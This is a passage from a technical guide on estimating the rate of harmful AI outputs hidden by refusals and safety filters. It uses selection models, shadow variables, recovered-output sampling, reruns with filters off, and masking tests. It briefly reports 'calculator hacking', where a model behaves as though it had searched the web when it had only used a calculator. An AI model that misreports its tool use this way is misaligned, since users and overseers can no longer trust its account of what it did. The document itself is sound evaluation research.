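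Pan's estimator ranks requests by their selection total and gives the most weight to those near the top, which lets researchers calculate from the data how far down the ranking to go. *Rate-Optimal Estimation of the Intercept in a Semiparametric Sample-Selection Model* (Goh, 2018) also uses ranks. Its estimator converges at a known rate, whereas the rates of the 1990 and 1998 estimators depend on features of the distributions that are hard to check. Under the weakest smoothness condition Goh considers, the error shrinks in proportion to *n*<sup>−2/5</sup>, so a log 100 times larger cuts the error by a factor of about 6 instead of the usual 10.

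Even with ranking, the estimator needs requests that almost always get an answer. If the top-ranked requests get answers only 95% of the time, the estimator converges to the severity of their visible outputs, which is still biased by the missing 5%.

Other estimators also recover the constant. Ronald Gallant and Douglas Nychka approximated the joint distribution of the errors with a flexible series, but Pan describes the method's conditions as difficult to verify. Songnian Chen and Yahong Zhou's method requires the errors to be jointly symmetric. This would be an odd assumption for refusals, since a small group of hostile requests gives the distribution of difficulty a long tail on one side only.

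### Easy prompts can't stand in for hostile ones

Most refusal logs contain many requests that almost always get an answer, such as requests for recipes. Suppose 60,000 of the ordinary requests in the example log each have at least a 99.9% chance of an answer, and 0.2% of their answers are harmful. The harm rate for those requests is then known almost exactly, but the 8,000 hidden risky outputs could still add anywhere from 0 to 8 percentage points to the overall rate.

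The linear severity model takes the constant from the recipe requests and adds the estimated effect of the risky tag. This avoids the problem only if the tag's effect is the same number of points throughout and unrecorded difficulty has the same distribution among recipe requests and risky prompts. The second assumption is hard to defend because recipe requests contain few real targets or concealed intentions.

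To measure the harm rate for hostile prompts, the operator needs a filter setting that lets the model answer those prompts in particular almost every time. Suppose the operator assigns a random slice of traffic to a very lenient setting, under which the model answers 98% of risky requests and 99.5% of ordinary ones. Only 0.68% of the slice's outputs are hidden, so Manski's worst-case bounds are 0.68 percentage points wide, and a selection model can add little. But loosening the filter can't reveal outputs for prompts that the model itself always declines.

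The rarer harm is, the closer to 1 the chance of an answer must be. Suppose 95% of the requests in a group get a visible answer, and 0.5% of those answers are harmful. If the hidden 5% are hostile requests that would produce harmful answers 60% of the time, the group's true harm rate is about 3.5%, seven times the visible rate. A 95% chance might be adequate for estimating wages, where the missing workers earn somewhat more or less than the others, but not for an outcome that may be concentrated in the missing records.

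### Yes-or-no harm labels

As in the Heckman model, a yes-or-no harm label needs its own method. Khan, Tamer and Yao (2024), in *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models*, replace the normal formula from the probit with sample selection by an unknown function of both totals:

$$P(Y_i=1 \mid S_i=1) = G(z_i\gamma,\; x_i\beta)$$

They adapt both standard approaches to this function. The matching version starts from a guess at β and finds, for each visible output, the other visible output with the most similar pair of totals. It predicts each output's label from its neighbour's, adjusts β to reduce the errors, and repeats. Instead of matching, the series version fits a smooth surface to the labels in each round. It is less noisy but much slower, since a surface with powers up to ten in each total has 121 terms. Matching generally doesn't converge, so the analyst needs a rule for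 when to stop.

The method assumes that both errors are independent of all the features. It doesn't estimate a constant, and it estimates the weights in β only relative to one feature whose weight is fixed at 1. An operator could learn, for example, that a prompt's topic matters three times as much as its language, but not how often answers would be harmful. That rate has to come from *G*, which approaches the true harm rate for a given *x*β as the chance of an answer approaches 1. Estimating it therefore requires the same kind of requests as before, those that are almost certain to get an answer.

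Klein, Shen and Vella (2011), in *Semiparametric selection models with binary outcomes*, base their estimator on a "high probability set" of cases, which are so likely to be observed that selection is no longer a problem. They use the data to choose which cases belong in the set. Both this paper and its published version, *Estimation of marginal effects in semiparametric selection models with binary outcomes* (2015), estimate the marginal effect, which is the change in the chance of harm when one feature changes. The visible harm rate in the set should also be close to the true rate, but only for the kinds of prompt in the set, which in a typical refusal log would be mostly easy ones.

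Boussim's method for categorical outcomes does estimate a level, without requiring any request to have a near-certain answer. If *p* is the harm rate for all requests and *v* the visible share, it writes the share of requests that are visible and harmful as

$$P(S=1, Y=1) = \frac{pv}{1-\omega(1-p)(1-v)}$$

where ω measures the association between harm and visibility. Two filter settings give two such equations. If ω is the same at both settings, the analyst can solve them for *p* and ω. The outcome can also have several unordered categories, each with its own ω, so an operator could estimate separate rates for cyber, biological and self-harm content.

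Keeping ω between −1 and 1, as described earlier, also limits the estimated harm rate. At ω = −1, the formula makes the harm rate among hidden outputs 2 − *p* times the visible rate, so the estimated hidden rate can never be more than twice the visible one. In the example log, that caps the hidden rate at about 5.1% and the overall rate at 3.1%. Adjusting for the risky tag put the hidden rate at 17.3%, which needs an ω of about −6. Boussim's claim that a value of ω between −1 and 1 can represent any pair of events is therefore false.

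An analyst who ignores the limit and solves the equations for the two-arm filter trial gets a no-refusal rate of 5.1%, close to the normal model's 5%. But a constant ω is then another assumption about the shape of the dependence, like the choice of copula.

### Estimators that need no instrument

Chamberlain also showed that recovering β without assuming an error distribution requires some further restriction when the chance of an answer depends on a single weighted sum of the features. The usual restriction is an instrument. Two recent papers rely on nonlinearity instead: *Locally robust semiparametric estimation of sample selection models without exclusion restrictions* (Pan and Zhang, 2024) and *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025).

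Both assume that the outcome is linear in the features but the chance of an answer is not. Suppose a higher moderation score sharply reduces the chance of an answer for short prompts but barely changes it for long ones. Many combinations of score and length then have the same chance of an answer but different predicted severities. Comparing these combinations separates the effects of score and length from the selection bias, much as a filter setting would.

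The 2025 paper's precise condition for two continuous features is that the ratio of their effects on the chance of an answer must vary, which it doesn't in a probit without interactions. If the model contains just one feature, and it is continuous, two different values of it must give the same chance of an answer. The chance must therefore both rise and fall, as it might if very short and very long prompts got answers more often than those in between. Pan and Zhang impose similar conditions. They allow machine learning to be used to estimate the chance of an answer, and use cross-fitting and a correction term to limit the effect of errors in that estimate.

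The nonlinearity of visibility is easy to check, because the log records visibility for every request. The linearity of severity is harder to check. The 2025 paper allows squared terms and interactions in the outcome equation as long as they don't absorb the nonlinearity in selection. In a refusal log they might, because a filter is supposed to track harm. If the filter is stricter about short prompts with high scores, the reason may be that those prompts lead to worse answers. A model that omits this interaction between length and score from the outcome equation attributes its effect on severity to selection.

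The 2025 paper applied its method to American wages, and many of its estimates fell outside the bounds from an earlier method by Bo Honoré and Luojia Hu, which assumes that selection depends on a single weighted sum. Changing one assumption about the selection equation was therefore enough to produce estimates outside the earlier method's bounds.

Neither paper estimates the constant, which is the counterpart of the harm rate. The 2025 paper sets it to zero because its method can't separate the constant from the selection bias, and Pan and Zhang estimate only the slopes. An operator would still need identification at infinity to estimate the harm rate with either method.

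### Double machine learning with an instrument

Double machine learning extends the cross-fitted doubly robust estimator described earlier to treatment effects. In *Double machine learning for sample selection models*, Bia, Huber and Lafférs (2020) add an instrument to allow for unrecorded causes that affect both visibility and the outcome. In a refusal log, the treatment might be a new set of standing instructions given to a random half of requests.

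The method first predicts each request's chance of an answer, π, from its features, treatment and instrument. It then predicts harm among visible outputs from the features, treatment and π, giving μ(*d*, *x*, π) for treatment *d*. The estimated effect is the average difference between the two predictions:

$$\Delta = E\big[\mu(1, X, \pi) - \mu(0, X, \pi)\big]$$

Including π makes treated and untreated visible outputs comparable. Averaging the predictions over visible outputs gives the harm rate that the answered requests would have had under each set of instructions. Averaging them over all requests gives only the difference in harm rates between treatments, provided that the treatment effect is the same for visible outputs as for all outputs with the same features and π.

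That assumption, which Bia and colleagues call conditional effect homogeneity, is doubtful for harm. Suppose the new instructions halve every prompt's chance of a harmful answer. In the example, the harm rate among visible risky outputs falls by 21 percentage points, from 42.5%. If the rate among hidden risky outputs started at 75%, as the normal model with a ρ of −0.5 implied, it falls by 37.5 points.

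Bia and colleagues also state a theorem about the average outcome under a single treatment in the whole population, but their identification argument covers only differences between treatments. Under effect homogeneity, selection biases each treatment's average by the same amount, so the bias cancels when the analyst subtracts one average from the other, but it remains in each average. In the filter trial, the visible harm rates are 3.40% in the lenient arm and 2.03% in the strict arm, so averaging the predictions over all requests gives 2.7%, while the true rate is 5%.

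Without further assumptions about shape, the instrument generally has to be continuous and change π substantially. A filter with two thresholds may not meet this condition, but an operator could draw thresholds at random from a range.

An output can also go missing at several stages, from the input filter to the output filter. Dolgikh and Potanin (2025), in *Double machine learning for causal inference in a multivariate sample selection model*, extend the method to several selection steps by controlling for the probability of each step separately. In their simulations, ignoring the separate steps could bias the results badly. Their method needs exclusion restrictions for the selection equations. To estimate effects in the whole population, it also needs every kind of request to have some chance of passing all the steps. Like the original method, it identifies treatment effects but not the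 level of the outcome.

### Shadow variables

A shadow variable predicts harm but, given harm and the recorded features, is independent of whether the output is visible. The log must record it for every request, including those with hidden outputs.

With a yes-or-no harm label, the calculation is the Rogan–Gladen correction used earlier for imperfect graders. Suppose a second model reads every prompt in the example log and flags those it expects to produce harmful answers. It flags 80% of the prompts whose visible answers were harmful and 10% of those whose visible answers were harmless. If it flags 24% of the prompts with hidden outputs, their harm rate is

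$$\frac{0.24 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} = 20\%$$

That makes 4,000 of the 20,000 hidden outputs harmful and the no-refusal rate 6.08%. The method doesn't need an instrument or a normal distribution, and it works even if the flag is quite inaccurate. But the flag's catch rate and false-alarm rate must be the same for hidden and visible outputs.

A risk score that reacts to the same words as the filter breaks this assumption, and the error can be large. Suppose the filter mostly refused harmless prompts containing alarming words, so only 5% of the hidden outputs would have been harmful. The second model flags 40% of the harmless hidden prompts, instead of 10%, and 90% of the harmful ones, which is 42.5% overall. The formula then gives a hidden harm rate of 46% and a no-refusal rate of 11.4%, when the true rates are 5% and 3.1%.

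A score can violate the assumption even if the filter never used it. For example, the score might measure the model's competence in the prompt's technical subject, using harmless test questions. A harmful answer usually requires both a dangerous request and a competent model. If a model that is weak in the subject produces a harmful answer, the request was probably unusually dangerous, and the filter was more likely to refuse it. Competence would therefore predict visibility among equally harmful outputs. The assumption is most plausible when refusal depends on the harm in the output itself, as with a filter that reads drafts and judges them accurately.

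Shadow variables may be more useful for answers that the operator deleted after delivery. The operator could score every answer before deleting it and keep only the score. That score might well be unrelated to whether a customer opted out of retention, once the analyst accounts for harm and customer type.

*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) develops a *weak* version of the shadow-variable method for outcomes with more than two levels. The classical method requires a shadow variable that distinguishes all the levels well enough to give a single answer, which a yes-or-no flag can't do for a five-point severity scale. The weak version keeps the assumption about visibility but drops this requirement. It finds every set of visibility probabilities, one for each outcome level, that would reproduce the scores of the hidden cases, then reports the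 lowest and highest averages those probabilities allow. For a yes-or-no harm label, any flag that is more common among harmful outputs is enough to give a single value, though the estimate is imprecise if the flag is only weakly related to harm.

The paper tested the method on 3,300 customer-service conversations that human annotators had rated from 1 to 5. Language models simulated which customers would leave a rating, and other prompts produced the shadow variables. Using a shadow variable reduced the average width of the range for the mean rating from 2.05 points to 0.23, and the midpoint of the narrower range was off by 0.06. Narrow factual questions, such as whether the conversation had resolved the customer's problem, gave the narrowest ranges. Adding a description of the customer to the prompt could improve predictions of the rating, but it made the shadow variable more likely to reflect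 traits that affected whether the customer left one.

The scoring model could assess the service from those conversations even when the customer left no rating. A refused request has no answer to assess, so the scoring model has only the prompt, which is also what an input filter uses to decide whether to block the request.

No one can test the assumption about visibility directly from a log, but the paper shows how to relax it by a chosen amount. Suppose that, among equally harmful outputs, the odds of being hidden for flagged and unflagged prompts can each differ from their average by up to a factor of two. In the 24% example, the no-refusal rate then lies between 3.2% and 9.0%, instead of at 6.08%, so an operator with a 5% limit would again need outside evidence. A score with three or more levels allows a partial check, because there may be no pair of visibility probabilities that fits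 all the levels at once. A clear misfit would be evidence against the assumption, but the check can't prove it.

### What each method needs and identifies

| Method | Main assumptions | Data needed | Does it identify the overall harm rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series estimation and pairwise matching | Features affect selection bias only through the chance of an answer; their effects on severity add up | Severity scores and an instrument | No, only how severity varies with features |
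| Identification at infinity, including Pan and Goh | The same, and some requests almost always get an answer | The same, with many highly visible requests | It identifies average severity, but this is credible only if hostile prompts are among the highly visible requests |
| Klein and colleagues | Selection bias is negligible above some chance of an answer | Harm labels and a highly visible group | No, only marginal effects; visible rates in the group apply to similar prompts |
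| Khan and colleagues | Both errors are independent of the features | Harm labels and features for both equations | No, only the relative weights of the features |
| Boussim | The association between harm and visibility is the same at both filter settings and lies between −1 and 1 | Two filter settings with no other link to harm | Yes, but hidden outputs can be at most twice as harmful as visible ones |
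| Pan and Zhang; *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* | The outcome is linear in the features and visibility is not | Severity scores and suitable features, usually continuous | No, only how severity varies with features |
| Double machine learning: Bia and colleagues; Dolgikh and Potanin | A valid instrument, no unrecorded causes shared by treatment and harm, and equal effects on visible and all outputs | A treatment and a strong instrument, usually continuous | No, only the difference between treatments |
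| Shadow variable, yes-or-no harm | Given harm and features, the score is unrelated to visibility | An informative score for every request | Yes |
| Weak shadow variable, several severity levels | The same | A score for every request, even a crude one | It gives a range for average severity, or a single value if the score distinguishes all levels |

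## Recovering hidden outputs to check the estimate

The methods so far infer the harm rate among hidden outputs from something else, such as a topic tag, an instrument or an assumed distribution. If the developer can recover a random sample of a few hundred hidden outputs, graders can measure that rate directly. The estimate then no longer depends on why the outputs were missing.

### Grading a random 500

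Suppose the operator of the example system can recover the output for any refused request. The operator draws 500 of the 20,000 hidden outputs at random, and graders find 73 of them harmful, or 14.6%. At that rate, 2,920 of the hidden outputs are harmful. Adding the 2,080 harmful visible outputs gives 5,000, so the no-refusal rate is 5.0%.

If *h* is the harm rate in the sample, *n* its size and 1 − π the hidden share, the 95% margin of error is

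$$1.96\,(1-\pi)\sqrt{\frac{h(1-h)}{n}} = 1.96 \times 0.2 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.146 \times 0.854}{500}} = 0.0062$$

The interval runs from 4.4% to 5.6%. The worst-case bounds, 2.08% to 22.08%, are 16 times as wide. The graders had to read only 2.5% of the hidden outputs to get the narrower interval. This small sample is enough because hidden outputs are a fifth of the log, so an error of three percentage points in their harm rate moves the overall rate by only 0.6 points.

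The interval excludes two of the earlier estimates for this log, the visible rate of 2.6% and the 8.7% that the normal model gave with a ρ of −0.5 within each tag. It just includes the tag-adjusted estimate of 5.54%. It also includes the operator's 5% limit, so 500 outputs are too few to show whether the true rate is above the limit. Grading 2,000 would narrow the interval to about 4.7% to 5.3%, but if the true rate is very close to 5%, even a much larger sample might not be enough.

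Splitting the sample by tag makes it more informative. Suppose 300 of the 500 outputs came from ordinary prompts, with 3 harmful, and 200 came from risky prompts, with 70 harmful. The hidden risky outputs then have an estimated harm rate of 35%, compared with 42.5% for the visible ones. This is some evidence that the filter refuses the safer requests among the risky ones, which the operator needed to show to justify removing it. The evidence is weak because the interval around 35% runs from about 28% to 42%, so its upper end is close to the visible rate.

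Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the risky prompts, so the operator could draw 380 of the 500 outputs from them and 120 from the ordinary ones. Each sampled output would then represent 21 hidden outputs if its prompt was risky and 100 if it was ordinary. If the harm rates stayed the same, the margin would fall from 0.62 to 0.44 points, the same as with a simple random sample of 1,000.

All of this requires random selection with known probabilities. If reviewers pick the 500 most alarming refusals and find 300 harmful, they still don't know how many of the other 19,500 are harmful. The no-refusal rate could still be anywhere from 2.38% to 21.88%.

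Failed recoveries cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose 50 of the random 500 outputs can't be recovered and 73 of the other 450 are harmful. The harm rate in the full sample is then between 14.6% and 24.6%, which puts the no-refusal rate between 5.0% and 7.0% before accounting for sampling error. Recovering those 50 outputs would improve the estimate more than drawing another 500.

Because one refusal can block the rest of a conversation, the operator should sample whole conversations or cluster the standard errors by conversation. Graders should also see recovered and visible outputs mixed together, since knowing that the system refused a request might make them stricter.

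### Choosing which outputs to recover

If recovering each output takes a lot of time or money, the operator may want to start with the most informative ones. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, tested this idea on 53,367 loans with known repayment outcomes from LendingClub, an American lender. Mansouri hid about 55% of the outcomes, using a rule that tripled the odds of hiding a default, and then recovered some of them in batches.

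The analysis estimated a prediction model's average error on its worst 5% of cases. It assumed only that, among similar borrowers, the odds of default differed between hidden and visible loans by at most a factor of three, which left a range of possible values for that error. Recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes, chosen by how much each could narrow the range, narrowed it by a median of 61% across 20 trials, compared with 16% when outcomes were recovered at random.

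Suppose the odds of harm differ between hidden and visible outputs with the same tag by at most a factor of two. The harm rate is then between 0.25% and 1.0% among hidden ordinary outputs, and between 27.0% and 59.6% among hidden risky ones. Recovering one risky output therefore narrows the range for the overall harm rate more than 40 times as much as recovering one ordinary output. If the operator recovered 3,200 hidden outputs (16% of them), all from risky prompts, the range would shrink by 39%.

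The best outputs to recover depend on what the operator wants to estimate. Ranking cases by the width of their possible range is right for a harm rate, but in Mansouri's experiment it did not narrow the range for the worst 5% of errors. The most uncertain loans had predictions near 50%, which are about equally wrong whether or not the borrower defaults.

The 16% figure understates how much random recovery helps. It is calculated as if each recovered outcome gave information only about its own case, but, as Mansouri acknowledges, a random sample also gives evidence about the cases still hidden. In the example, recovering 3,200 outputs at random would give an interval of about 4.8% to 5.2%, a sixth as wide as the original range, with no assumption about odds. To estimate a harm rate, it is therefore sensible to select outputs at random within each tag, taking more from the tags where harm is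 most uncertain.

### Where recovered outputs come from

The example assumed that every hidden output was recoverable. In practice the operator has three possible sources, and they don't measure the same thing:

| Source | Hidden outputs it covers | Harm rate it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts the developer kept | Answers that a filter stopped during or after writing | Withheld rate, and the no-refusal rate for those requests |
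| Refused requests rerun with the filter off, in an isolated test | Requests that a filter blocked before the model wrote anything | No-refusal rate |
| Answers from a fallback model | Filter refusals that another model then answered | Delivered rate of the two models together |

Saved drafts are the best evidence because they are the hidden outputs themselves. Their main weakness is that some are incomplete because the filter stopped the model partway.

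A rerun produces a new answer to the old request, and only graders see it. The new answer can substitute for the blocked draft if the filter judged only the prompt, but not if it read the draft. Suppose a prompt leads to a harmful draft 10% of the time, and the filter blocks 90% of harmful drafts and 1% of harmless ones. About 91% of the blocked drafts are harmful, but a rerun is harmful only 10% of the time. An analyst who replaced the blocked drafts with reruns would estimate a harm rate of 2%, when the true rate is 10%. The developer can avoid this error by grading the blocked drafts themselves, if they were saved, or by rerunning a random sample of all requests, including answered ones, and using only the new answers.

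Rerunning some answered requests is worthwhile in any case. In the example, if the filter judges only prompts, the harm rate of the new outputs should match the logged 2.6%. A clear difference would suggest that the test doesn't reproduce the deployed system, perhaps because it lacks the original instructions, conversation history or tools.

The model's own refusals remain even with the filter off. If 4,000 of the example's hidden outputs were such refusals, the estimate would keep a range of 4 percentage points that rerunning the deployed model could not eliminate. The operator can report that range or restrict the estimate to a system without the filter.

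Fallback answers are the easiest to obtain. When a safety classifier declines a request, Anthropic's API can pass it to another Claude model, sometimes a less capable one. Suppose a fallback model answered 15,000 of the 20,000 refused requests and 450 of its answers were harmful. The two models' combined delivered rate would be 2,530 / 100,000, or 2.53%. Like the combined score for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 earlier, this figure is not an estimate of what the first model would have done without refusals. A less capable model may fail to write the working instructions the first model would have produced, and a model with weaker safeguards may comply more often.

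The log has to show which model answered. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, records both the requested model and the one that answered, according to the institute's *Fallbacks*. Looking only for refusals would miss some cases where another model answered. After one fallback, Anthropic may send the rest of the conversation straight to the second model for about an hour, and those turns contain no refusal.

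A log may also omit the reason for a refusal. UK AISI warns that the API doesn't report the refusal category when a fallback answers, but Anthropic's documentation shows the category in the handoff marker. The two pages may describe different versions of the API, so an analyst should check whether a log records the category before using it to count fallbacks.

### Why regenerating an answer can repeat the refusal

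OpenAI has tested rerunning requests on a large scale, though for a different purpose. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next answer. An AI grader then checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims about using tools. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four ChatGPT deployments between August 2025 and March 2026.

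Across 60 pairs of category and model release, the predicted and realised rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The rates ranged from about 1 to more than 300 cases per 100,000 answers, so a forecast can be wrong by a factor of two without lowering this correlation much. For example, the GPT-5.4 forecast for harassment was 36.5 per 100,000, but the realised rate was 63.4.

The largest forecast error was 21-fold, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched the web. The forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate answers in its own conversations and compared the results with production. They concluded that most of the large errors came from differences between the test and the live system. Without those differences, the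 largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. A developer rerunning refused requests could make similar errors.

On average, the GPT-5.4 forecast was no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The forecast had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by at least half.

The study excludes OpenAI's API traffic, Enterprise customers, the coding tool Codex, Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, any conversation with a file attachment, and users who don't allow their data to be used for improving models. A separate experiment on simulating tools did use employees' Codex sessions. People building their own applications through the API may send different requests, so the rates and the accuracy of the forecasts may not apply to them.

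Williams and colleagues don't explain in the paper or its appendices how they scored refused or blocked turns. The graders labelled only the final answer in each conversation, and two categories, violent and non-violent wrongdoing, require the model to comply with the request. A refusal counts as harmless under those definitions. The resulting figures are closest to a delivered rate.

The method therefore can't replace a rerun with the filter off. A model that refused a request will usually refuse it again under the same safeguards. Anthropic sends later turns straight to the fallback model for this reason, since a request to the first model "would predictably be declined again". If 5% of the example's refused requests were answered on a second try, those 1,000 answers would come mostly from borderline prompts, so they would be another unrepresentative sample. Agreement between forecast and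 production doesn't help either, because both count hidden outputs as harmless.

Tools make reruns harder. If the model complies with a previously refused request, it might edit files or send messages, and doing this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to measure. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. A judge model then compared pairs of real and simulated sessions. When the simulator had only basic information, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had a copy of the code, past tool responses and similar aids, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing. The test used OpenAI's internal coding sessions, and refused requests may involve more unusual tools than those sessions did.

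### Weighting samples when harm is rare

Random sampling requires a very large sample when harm is very rare. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. They suggest oversampling the conversations where failures are more likely and then correcting for the bias. The sample of 380 risky and 120 ordinary outputs is a small example of this method.

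*Importance weighting* applies the same idea to the different answers a model could give to one prompt. Let *p*(*x*) be the chance that the model gives answer *x*. The analyst draws *k* answers from another distribution, *q*, in which harmful answers are more common, and gives each a weight of *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*). With *Y* = 1 for a harmful answer, the estimated chance of harm is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,Y_i$$

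Suppose harmful answers have a probability of 1 in 10,000 under *p* and 20% under *q*, and every harmful answer has the same weight, 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005. About 100 of 500 draws from *q* are harmful, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Its standard error is about 9% of the estimate. A sample of 500 answers from *p* would contain no harmful answers 95% of the time.

Angell and colleagues found that this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling to produce matching estimates, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The estimate is unbiased if *q* can produce every harmful answer that *p* can. If *q* almost never produces some kind of harmful answer, the few that appear get very large weights, and a sample that contains none will give an estimate that looks precise but is too low. As before, the effective sample size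 can't show that a kind of answer is missing from the sample.

The result is the probability that the deployed model gives a harmful answer to that prompt, counting refusals as harmless. Averaging it over a random sample of requests gives a delivered rate. This is still not a no-refusal rate, even though harm was made easier to find, because the weights restore the deployed model's own tendency to refuse.

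The operator can also split a rare probability into a chain of larger ones. If 10% of answers pass a first severity threshold, 10% of those pass a second, and 4% of those pass the threshold for harm, the overall rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.04, or 0.04%. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this approach to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, in some cases from as few as 200 evaluations. They generated the prompts artificially and warn that the probabilities don't estimate how common such answers are in deployment. To get a harm rate for a log, the operator would have to start the chain with a random sample of real requests.

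### A masking test

An analyst who can't recover any hidden outputs can still test the estimators on visible ones. The idea is to hide some known outputs by a rule that mimics refusal and see which estimators recover the right answer:

1. Treat the 80,000 visible outputs, with their known harm rate of 2.6%, as if they were the whole log.
2. Choose a rule that hides outputs for risky prompts more often, and harmful outputs more often than harmless ones with the same tag.
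3. Hide outputs at random according to the rule, recalculate any features that used the hidden labels, and run every estimator on the rest.
4. Repeat this many times. For each estimator, record the average error and how often the 95% interval contains 2.6%.

Suppose the rule hides 10% of harmless and 25% of harmful outputs for ordinary prompts, and 50% of harmless and 75% of harmful ones for risky prompts. The odds of hiding a harmful output are then three times those of hiding a harmless one with the same tag. On average, about 10,000 of the 80,000 outputs are hidden, with these results:

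| Method | Estimated harm rate | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Visible rate | 1.02% | −1.58 |
| Adjustment for the tag | 1.75% | −0.85 |
| Adjustment for the tag, with an assumed odds ratio of 3 | 2.60% | 0 |
| Worst-case bounds | 0.89%–13.49% | Contain the true rate |

The interval around the tag-adjusted estimate would extend only about 0.1 percentage points in each direction, so it would almost never contain 2.6%. The third method is exact only because the analyst supplied the odds ratio used to hide the outputs, which nobody knows for real refusals.

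A test of the Heckman model also needs a simulated instrument, such as two randomly assigned levels of strictness. If the analyst builds the hiding rule from normal errors, the Heckman model will do well because the rule matches its assumption. At least one rule should therefore hide a small, very harmful group of requests, like the hostile traffic that made the normal model inaccurate earlier.

Mansouri ran a test of this kind with the 20 sets of hidden loan outcomes. When the method assumed the correct odds ratio of three, its estimated ranges contained the true tail error in only 11 to 14 of the 20 trials, depending on the prediction model and the definition of the tail. Widening the ranges to allow for sampling variation raised this to 19 or 20 trials. When the method assumed an odds ratio below two, the unwidened ranges never contained the true error.

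Twenty trials are too few to measure coverage well. An interval that contains the true value in 19 of 20 trials could have a true coverage rate from about 75% to nearly 100%. With 1,000 trials, the margin of error around 95% is roughly 1.4 percentage points.

A failed test is more informative than a passed one. An estimator that can't recover outputs hidden by a plausible rule shouldn't be trusted with real refusals. Passing shows only that it can handle rules like the ones tested, on requests that got an answer. In Mansouri's loan data, 180,903 of the 390,644 applications had recorded credit scores below the lender's minimum, and none of them led to a loan. Hiding and recovering the outcomes of issued loans can't show how those applicants would have repaid. Similarly, hiding and recovering answered outputs can't show what a system would have produced for prompts it always refuses.

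A recovered sample makes the masking test more realistic. In the random 500, the odds of harm were about 0.7 times as high for hidden risky outputs as for visible ones, and about twice as high for hidden ordinary outputs as for visible ones. The analyst can set the hiding rule to match these ratios instead of guessing a factor of three. The hospital study in Addis Ababa was more realistic still, because its hidden results belonged to patients who had actually declined part of the offer.

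### What to report

A published harm rate should come with enough information for someone else to see how much of it is measurement and how much is assumption. For the example log, that would be:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm rate, with its definition | No-refusal rate of 5.0% (95% interval 4.4%–5.6%); delivered rate of 2.08%; answered rate of 2.6% |
| Hidden share by cause | 20,000 of 100,000 requests, with separate counts for filter stops, refusals written by the model, errors and deleted answers |
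| Worst-case bounds | 2.08%–22.08% |
| Assumptions | The 500 recovered outputs are a random sample, they match what the system would have produced, and the graders labelled them correctly |
| Checks | Share of the sample recovered, harm rate in reruns of answered requests, the graders' error rates, and results of every masking test, including failures |

The counts by cause matter because standard tools can merge the causes. In Inspect, a test item that the model refuses typically scores zero, which UK AISI describes as "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". An optional setting records refusals as errors instead.

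If the operator has no recovered sample, the first row should give the estimates from several models that fit the log about equally well, such as the 4.4%, 5.0% and 6.3% from the three copulas in the filter trial. That row should also give the odds ratio at which the operator's decision would change.
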